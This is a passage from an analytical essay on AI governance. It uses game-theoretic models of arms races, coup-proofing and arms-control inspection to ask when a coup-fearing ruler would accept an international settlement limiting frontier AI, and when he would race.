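A nuclear weapon would have helped Saddam or Gaddafi keep foreign armies away, but rulers can't use one against a crowd in their own capital or a general they suspect of plotting. AI could help against both foreign and domestic enemies, so rulers may have stronger reasons to want it than the history of nuclear programmes suggests.

Chemical weapons are a closer match for AI in this respect. Way and Weeks cite Gregory Koblentz, who argues that chemical and biological weapons can protect leaders from internal threats, with Saddam as his main example. Saddam's forces killed thousands of Kurds with poison gas in the town of Halabja in 1988. Yet he had his chemical weapons destroyed three years later, under heavy foreign pressure. He had just put down large uprisings with tanks, artillery and helicopters, so he could still terrorise the population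 without gas. A ruler might likewise give up frontier AI if he could keep his cameras, informers and ordinary software.

AI is also more useful than a nuclear weapons programme when bought in parts. Libya could not run the centrifuges it imported, and an unfinished bomb is no deterrent. China's local police use facial recognition and language models that they could not have built themselves. Coup-proofing would therefore do less damage to a ruler's use of AI than it did to Gaddafi's attempt to build a bomb.

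Staying at the frontier of AI may be harder than building a bomb, though. North Korea's first successful nuclear test came more than 60 years after the first American one, and a bomb with a 60-year-old design can still deter an invasion. An AI model that arrived even two years late would probably be worse than one the ruler could download. His programme would have to be well managed every year, not just until its first success, and rulers who divide their institutions and punish bad news would find that difficult.

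A ruler could let private companies manage AI development, whereas Iraq and Libya had no private nuclear weapons industry. Companies can learn from their customers and competitors when their products are poor. But the ruler would have to let them hire on merit and report their failures honestly, as Kim Jong Un did with his missile scientists. Kim could take that risk because missiles are of little use in a coup. A ruler has more to fear from his AI engineers, so he would be more tempted to interfere with their work, even though he most needed them to be independent.

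## When a ruler would turn down a guaranteed share of AI's benefits

Gaddafi gave up a failing nuclear programme, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions. An AI settlement could offer a ruler far more, because advanced AI might create so much wealth that even a modest share would be worth more than his country's economy today.

### Why abundance favours a sure share

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) that the prospect of such wealth should make rivals less willing to fight over it, because people value extra resources less the more they already have. He represents this with logarithmic utility, which gives every doubling of wealth the same value, so going from $100 million to $200 million is worth no more than going from $100,000 to $200,000.

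Drexler compares taking half of the world's resources with taking 90 per cent. The table applies this comparison to two countries that start with equal resources, using natural logarithms. The last column assumes that a country ends up no better off than it is now if it tries to take 90 per cent and fails.

| Growth in total resources | Value of gaining half | Value of gaining 90 per cent | Chance of failure above which half is better |
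|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8% |

In both rows, taking 90 per cent is worth 0.59 more than taking half. When resources grow only 1.5 times, that gain is more than the value of an even split, so a country might accept a large risk to get it. When they grow 1,000 times, the gain is small compared with the 6.91 the country could safely get from an even split. If failure could also mean a devastating war, as Drexler warns, the country should accept even less risk.

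Drexler thinks logarithmic utility understates his case, because most people would care far more about doubling their present income than about doubling an enormous windfall, and the formula values both equally. He adds that the argument works only if decision-makers understand the prospect in advance and face something like a single choice. If they instead faced a series of small choices, each about the next bit of growth, the first row of the table would apply.

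He also says that abundance may not weaken the desire for power. Everyone can live well even if some remain much richer than others, but "the value placed on power over others remains problematic". He believes countries with unequal resources can still be safe from one another. This does not extend to a ruler's safety from his own generals, because a country has only one head of government however rich it becomes.

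### Race models in which the country decides

Two models of the AI race treat each country as a single decision-maker. In one, *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race to build artificial superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all mental tasks. They describe states as rational agents that put their own survival first. A race could lead to war, uncontrollable AI or a dangerous concentration of power at home, so they argue that each state would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. In this model, states can avoid the race by checking on each other well enough to establish trust.

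Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a successful coup far more likely. They count this as a drawback for the state. But a ruler who expects to be in control himself might see it as the main reason to build a superintelligence.

Their payoffs change if a ruler also gains K at home from having his own programme. Holding back together is still worth 10 to him, but racing alone is now worth 2 + K and racing against a rival is worth 1 + K. If K is more than 8, he races even when he is certain that the other country won't. If K is more than 9, he would rather have both countries race than have both hold back. Better inspections can't solve that problem, because he doesn't want the restraint they would guarantee.

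Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, also make countries the players. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace of development. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI or new weapons of mass destruction. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of still coming first. Accelerating against a cautious rival then pays if

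(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c.

For example, suppose A is 100, B is 60, x is 0.3 and c is 10. Accelerating gains a country 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than c, so if both countries are being cautious, neither has a reason to accelerate. But a leader who puts a value of 20 on the extra power at home that comes with winning would act as if A were 120. He would gain 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than c, so he would accelerate.

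One leader of this kind is enough to start a race. In RAND's model, a country always does better to accelerate once its rival has, because it will suffer the shared harm either way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge several omissions, including private companies, additional countries and countries with unequal stakes, but they don't discuss leaders whose stakes differ from their country's.

### Leaders who gain more than their countries

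In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli built a model of war around this difference. They define a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from a war divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. A leader who would take 6 per cent of the spoils but owns only 2 per cent of the wealth at stake has a bias of 3. If his bias is 1, he weighs the war as his country would. The gains can include power or personal recognition as well as money.

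In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. A country's expected gain from war is 20 and its expected loss, including the cost of fighting, is 30, so an unbiased leader prefers peace and would pay up to 10 to keep it. A leader with a bias above 1.5 prefers war. If his bias is 3 and the other leader is unbiased, a payment of exactly 10 is enough to keep him from war. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent the war.

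Two unbiased leaders who can make an enforceable agreement never fight in this model, because war destroys wealth they could have divided. Jackson and Morelli therefore attribute the danger to differences between a leader's interests and the country's, which can lead to war even when both sides know each other's strength and are free to bargain.

The example assumes that a leader takes the same share of a payment as he would of the spoils. If he took only 2 per cent of the payment, matching his share of the country's wealth, the leader with a bias of 3 would need a payment of 30 to give up the war, and the other country would refuse. A payment to a country may therefore not satisfy its ruler if too little of it reaches him.

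Jackson and Morelli also find that citizens can benefit from having a biased leader, since other countries may pay him to keep the peace. In negotiations over AI, a ruler who seemed to prefer racing might likewise get a larger share of the benefits. He would then have a reason to exaggerate his fear of a coup, and other governments would struggle to tell how afraid he really was.

### A rule for when to settle

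Drexler's argument is about how much a ruler values a share, and Jackson and Morelli's is about how much of the benefit goes to him. A ruler who fears removal also has to consider whether he will still be in office to enjoy it. A simple rule puts these considerations together. He should settle if

s × u(x) ≥ (1 − d) × p × w × u(W).

Here x is the share the ruler gets by settling, W is the share he gets by winning the race, and u measures how much he values a share of a given size. His chance of keeping office is s under the settlement and w after winning. The race ends in catastrophe with chance d, and if it doesn't, he wins with chance p. He gets nothing if he loses the race or loses office.

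The numbers in the next table are illustrative, because nobody has measured s or w for any ruler. In this example, u is the square root function, settling gives the ruler 50 out of 100, and the winner of a race takes all 100. His chance of winning is 50 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent.

| Case | s | w | Value of settling | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He ignores his own survival | 1 | 1 | 7.07 | 4.50 |
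| Winning would make him much safer | 0.50 | 0.95 | 3.54 | 4.28 |
| The settlement lets him use ordinary AI tools at home | 0.65 | 0.95 | 4.60 | 4.28 |
| His programme produces disloyal developers | 0.50 | 0.70 | 3.54 | 3.15 |

If only the country's income mattered, settling would be clearly better. Once the ruler's survival counts, he races, even though the settlement still suits the country. He settles if permitted tools raise s above about 0.60, or if the people who build his AI become such a threat that w falls below about 0.79.

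Dividing both sides of the rule by w shows that only the ratio of the two survival chances matters. With these numbers, the ruler refuses a settlement that suits his country if s is less than about 64 per cent of w. A ruler whose present coup-proofing gives him a 90 per cent chance of keeping office would settle, because winning could hardly make him safer. Rulers who expect to fall without new protection are the most likely to refuse.

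Greater abundance does less to make a ruler settle than Drexler's argument might suggest. With u as the square root, making both shares 1,000 times larger multiplies both sides of the rule by the same amount, so his choice stays the same. Drexler could reply that the ruler of such a rich country would hardly care whether he had half of the benefits or all of them. But even if he didn't care at all, he would settle only if s were at least 0.43, down from 0.60. More wealth couldn't lower that threshold further, because he would still be comparing his chance of surviving in office with his chance of winning and then surviving.

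### Bargaining over the share

A ruler who refuses half might accept more. With s at 0.5 and w at 0.95, he would settle for 73 out of 100. A rival leader who had the same chance of winning but did not fear for his own position would accept as little as 20, so the two could agree on a split of, say, 75 and 25. Two frightened rulers would each need at least 73, so no division could satisfy both. Similarly, in Jackson and Morelli's example, a payment works between a biased leader and an unbiased one but not between two strongly biased leaders.

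Most rulers have a far less than even chance of winning. One with a 5 per cent chance would settle for less than 1 out of 100, even with s at 0.5. The rule therefore suggests that only the few rulers with a serious chance of reaching the frontier first could use the race to demand a large share.

That changes if a programme protects the ruler at home even when it loses the race. Suppose that losing leaves him with 10 out of 100 and a 90 per cent chance of keeping office. The value of racing in the second row of the table then rises by 1.28 to 5.56, and he would settle for half only if s were at least 0.79. If losing left the ruler who has a 5 per cent chance of winning with 1 out of 100 and the same 90 per cent chance of keeping office, he would want about 6 to settle, up from less than 1. This is a reason to race only if the programme gives him protection that he couldn't get from bought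 or open-weight tools.

In the second row, the ruler would switch to settling if he put the chance of catastrophe above about 26 per cent. Tegmark thinks a ruler who understood uncontrollable AI would want to stop it. The ruler would also switch if he put his chance of winning below about 41 per cent, so advisers who exaggerate his programme's progress could persuade him to refuse a deal he would otherwise accept.

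### How soon the ruler needs protection

The rule also leaves out timing. A ruler who faces a 7 per cent chance of removal each year has roughly an even chance of keeping office for ten years. A frontier programme would take time to build, and he would face the same yearly danger until it could protect him.

If the programme took five years, he would have about a 71 per cent chance of still being in office when it was ready. Even if it then protected him completely, w could be no higher than 0.71 over the ten years, so racing would be worth at most 3.18, less than the 3.54 he gets from settling. With these numbers, the programme has to make him completely safe within about three and a half years for racing to be worth more than settling.

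A ruler who wants to stay for 20 years, however, does better by racing. Without better protection, his chance of lasting that long falls to 25 per cent, so settling is worth only 1.77. Racing is still worth 3.18, because the five dangerous years are the same. An independent programme therefore makes more sense for a fairly young ruler who expects trouble later than for one who fears a coup soon and needs loyal guards and whatever surveillance he can buy now.

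A settlement could also make the ruler's position worse than it is today. If it reduced the danger from foreign rivals, his army would have less reason to stay loyal, at least by McMahon and Slantchev's reasoning. The public might object if he had promised them national greatness and then accepted foreign limits.

### Can money make a ruler safer?

Income from a settlement seems likely to make a ruler safer, since it can pay for cameras, guards and the loyalty of officers. If it had no effect on the ruler's safety, s would stay the same. How much the income helps depends on who receives it and what happens to it after a coup.

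For example, a general might get 3 for staying loyal, 8 if he seizes power, and nothing if he tries and fails. With an even chance of success, a coup is worth 4 to him, so he rebels. If a settlement brings in an extra 6 and the ruler gives the general half of it, loyalty is worth 6. The general still rebels, because a coup is now worth 7: like the disloyal vizier, he would get the whole payment if he succeeded.

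Other countries could make the same money more useful to the ruler by promising to suspend payments after a coup. The general's attempt would again be worth only 4, and he would stay loyal. But the promise might not be believable. If those countries stopped paying the new government, it would have no reason to keep limiting its AI, so they would be tempted to pay whoever was in power. Democracies might also be unwilling to guarantee a dictator's job.

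Paying citizens directly could have the opposite effect. A ruler with $10 billion a year could give $100,000 each to 100,000 officers and officials, while the same money split among 20 million citizens would come to $500 each. Citizens who received it from an international fund would depend less on the government for jobs and favours, and could use some of it to support the opposition. But they might also be more content and less likely to protest, particularly if the ruler got the credit. He could try to tax the money back, but people would know what he had taken.

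No country has received a share of AI's benefits on these terms, so this argument rests on theory. It suggests that two offers of the same size could affect a ruler's decision very differently. A ruler might accept payments they controlled but refuse a larger sum that went straight to the public.

A settlement could also provide computing power or access to advanced models. If it put no conditions on their use, a ruler could use them to search messages and investigate officials, so an international share would give him some internal control after all. The other countries would have to worry about what else he might do with the computers. Jackson and Morelli show that when nobody can enforce an agreement, a generous payment may strengthen the country that receives it enough to make it attack. In their example, a payment of 8 keeps the peace, but a payment of 10 leads to war. A large grant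 of AI chips could similarly help a ruler restart the programme he was supposed to give up.

Money would probably be least useful to a ruler who wants to command an armed force without generals, because he can pay his generals more but still needs them to obey.

### What inspectors might learn

Other countries would want proof that a ruler was keeping to a settlement, and letting them collect it could put him in danger. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of problem is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government defeat the country they are inspecting. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reveal cheating without endangering the inspected country.

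In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm and another decides how to respond. If the second state could monitor the first without learning anything else of military value, the two could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspections would catch any cheating at once, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. But inspections may also reveal information that the second state would rather exploit than keep to a deal. It could use that information to help overthrow the first state's regime, among other things, so the model is relevant to rulers as well as countries.

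Iraq is their clearest case. During the 1990s the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents remove him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam's palaces because the buildings were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. Almost all of Iraq's obstruction of inspectors happened at sites like these.

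Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That may go too far, since frightened officials also helped keep Iraq's disclosures incomplete. But in recorded conversations, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether a request from inspectors would threaten the regime's internal security.

An AI settlement could create the same problem if a ruler's security services used the computers that inspectors wanted to examine. The inspectors might ask to see what a data centre's chips were doing to find out whether it was training a forbidden model. They could then discover which generals the ruler was watching, or which ones his surveillance had missed, and either would be useful to a foreign government that wanted to help a plot.

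In the rule, intrusive inspection lowers s. If ordinary AI tools raised s to 0.65 but inspections brought it back down to 0.55, settling would be worth 3.89 and the ruler would race.

Past agreements suggest ways to reduce the danger. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could report on ships that took years to build in the open. They failed to limit aircraft or land forces, which were harder to count from outside. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that foreign governments could observe without entering them. If they are right, a settlement might require little access to a ruler's secrets.

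When inspectors do have to enter a site, an agreement can limit what they examine. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to its own. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower checks, including a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. A comparable device for AI would show that a cluster was training a very large model without revealing what data the cluster held.

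Katzke and Futerman also suggest keeping the clusters used to train superintelligence away from the computers that run military AI. A ruler could keep his police computers separate too, so that inspectors would have no reason to visit them. This would become less effective if developers learned to train frontier models across many small data centres or with far fewer chips. Inspectors would then have to search more places, possibly including those belonging to the secret police.

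Countries could also appoint a neutral body to do the inspections and report only whether each side was complying. But Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq gives a nervous ruler good reason to distrust it.

### Limits on training and limits on use

A ruler's answer would also depend on what the settlement forbade. It could cap the training of frontier models but leave governments free to use existing AI at home. Or it could restrict domestic uses too, for example by banning mass surveillance or armed police robots.

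Katzke and Futerman favour a treaty that covers only projects to develop frontier general-purpose systems. They think a treaty on all AI would be unworkable, because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart and the technology will spread throughout society. They would leave autonomous drones, cyberwarfare tools and systems that could design biological weapons to separate agreements.

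They propose this because it would be easier to verify, but it would also suit many rulers. If only training were capped, a ruler could keep his facial recognition, search his officials' bank records and run open-weight models on his own computers. He would give up the chance to replace his generals with a much more capable system, but nobody else would have one either, so he would have less to fear from a foreign rival or an ambitious developer at home. In the earlier example, he would settle if the tools he kept raised s to 0.65.

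Restricting domestic uses would take those tools away. With s back at 0.5, the ruler would refuse half the benefits, though he might accept a larger share. If he also had to dismantle surveillance that already protected him and s fell to 0.4, he would refuse even if the other countries offered him all the benefits, because he would not accept any share with s below 0.43.

These restrictions would also need the most intrusive inspections. A satellite can spot a large new data centre, but it can't show whether the police are using an ordinary server to track dissidents. Inspectors would have to examine police systems and interior ministries, where a ruler has most to hide from his domestic enemies.

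Governments that care about people living under dictatorships therefore face an unpleasant choice. A dictator would accept a narrow cap more readily, partly because it would leave him free to repress his citizens. If the settlement included stronger protections for them, he might reject it and continue a race that endangers everyone, including those citizens. Governments could compromise by agreeing on the cap first and negotiating over domestic uses separately, much as the nuclear deal with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants but gave inspectors no access to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. But once the cap was agreed, the dictator would have little reason to negotiate over domestic uses.

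The two kinds of settlement could also be hard to separate. A government can enforce a cap on training by limiting how many advanced chips each country has, but transcribing and searching a whole population's phone calls takes many chips too, so a ruler might object to the limit even if he didn't want to build a frontier model.
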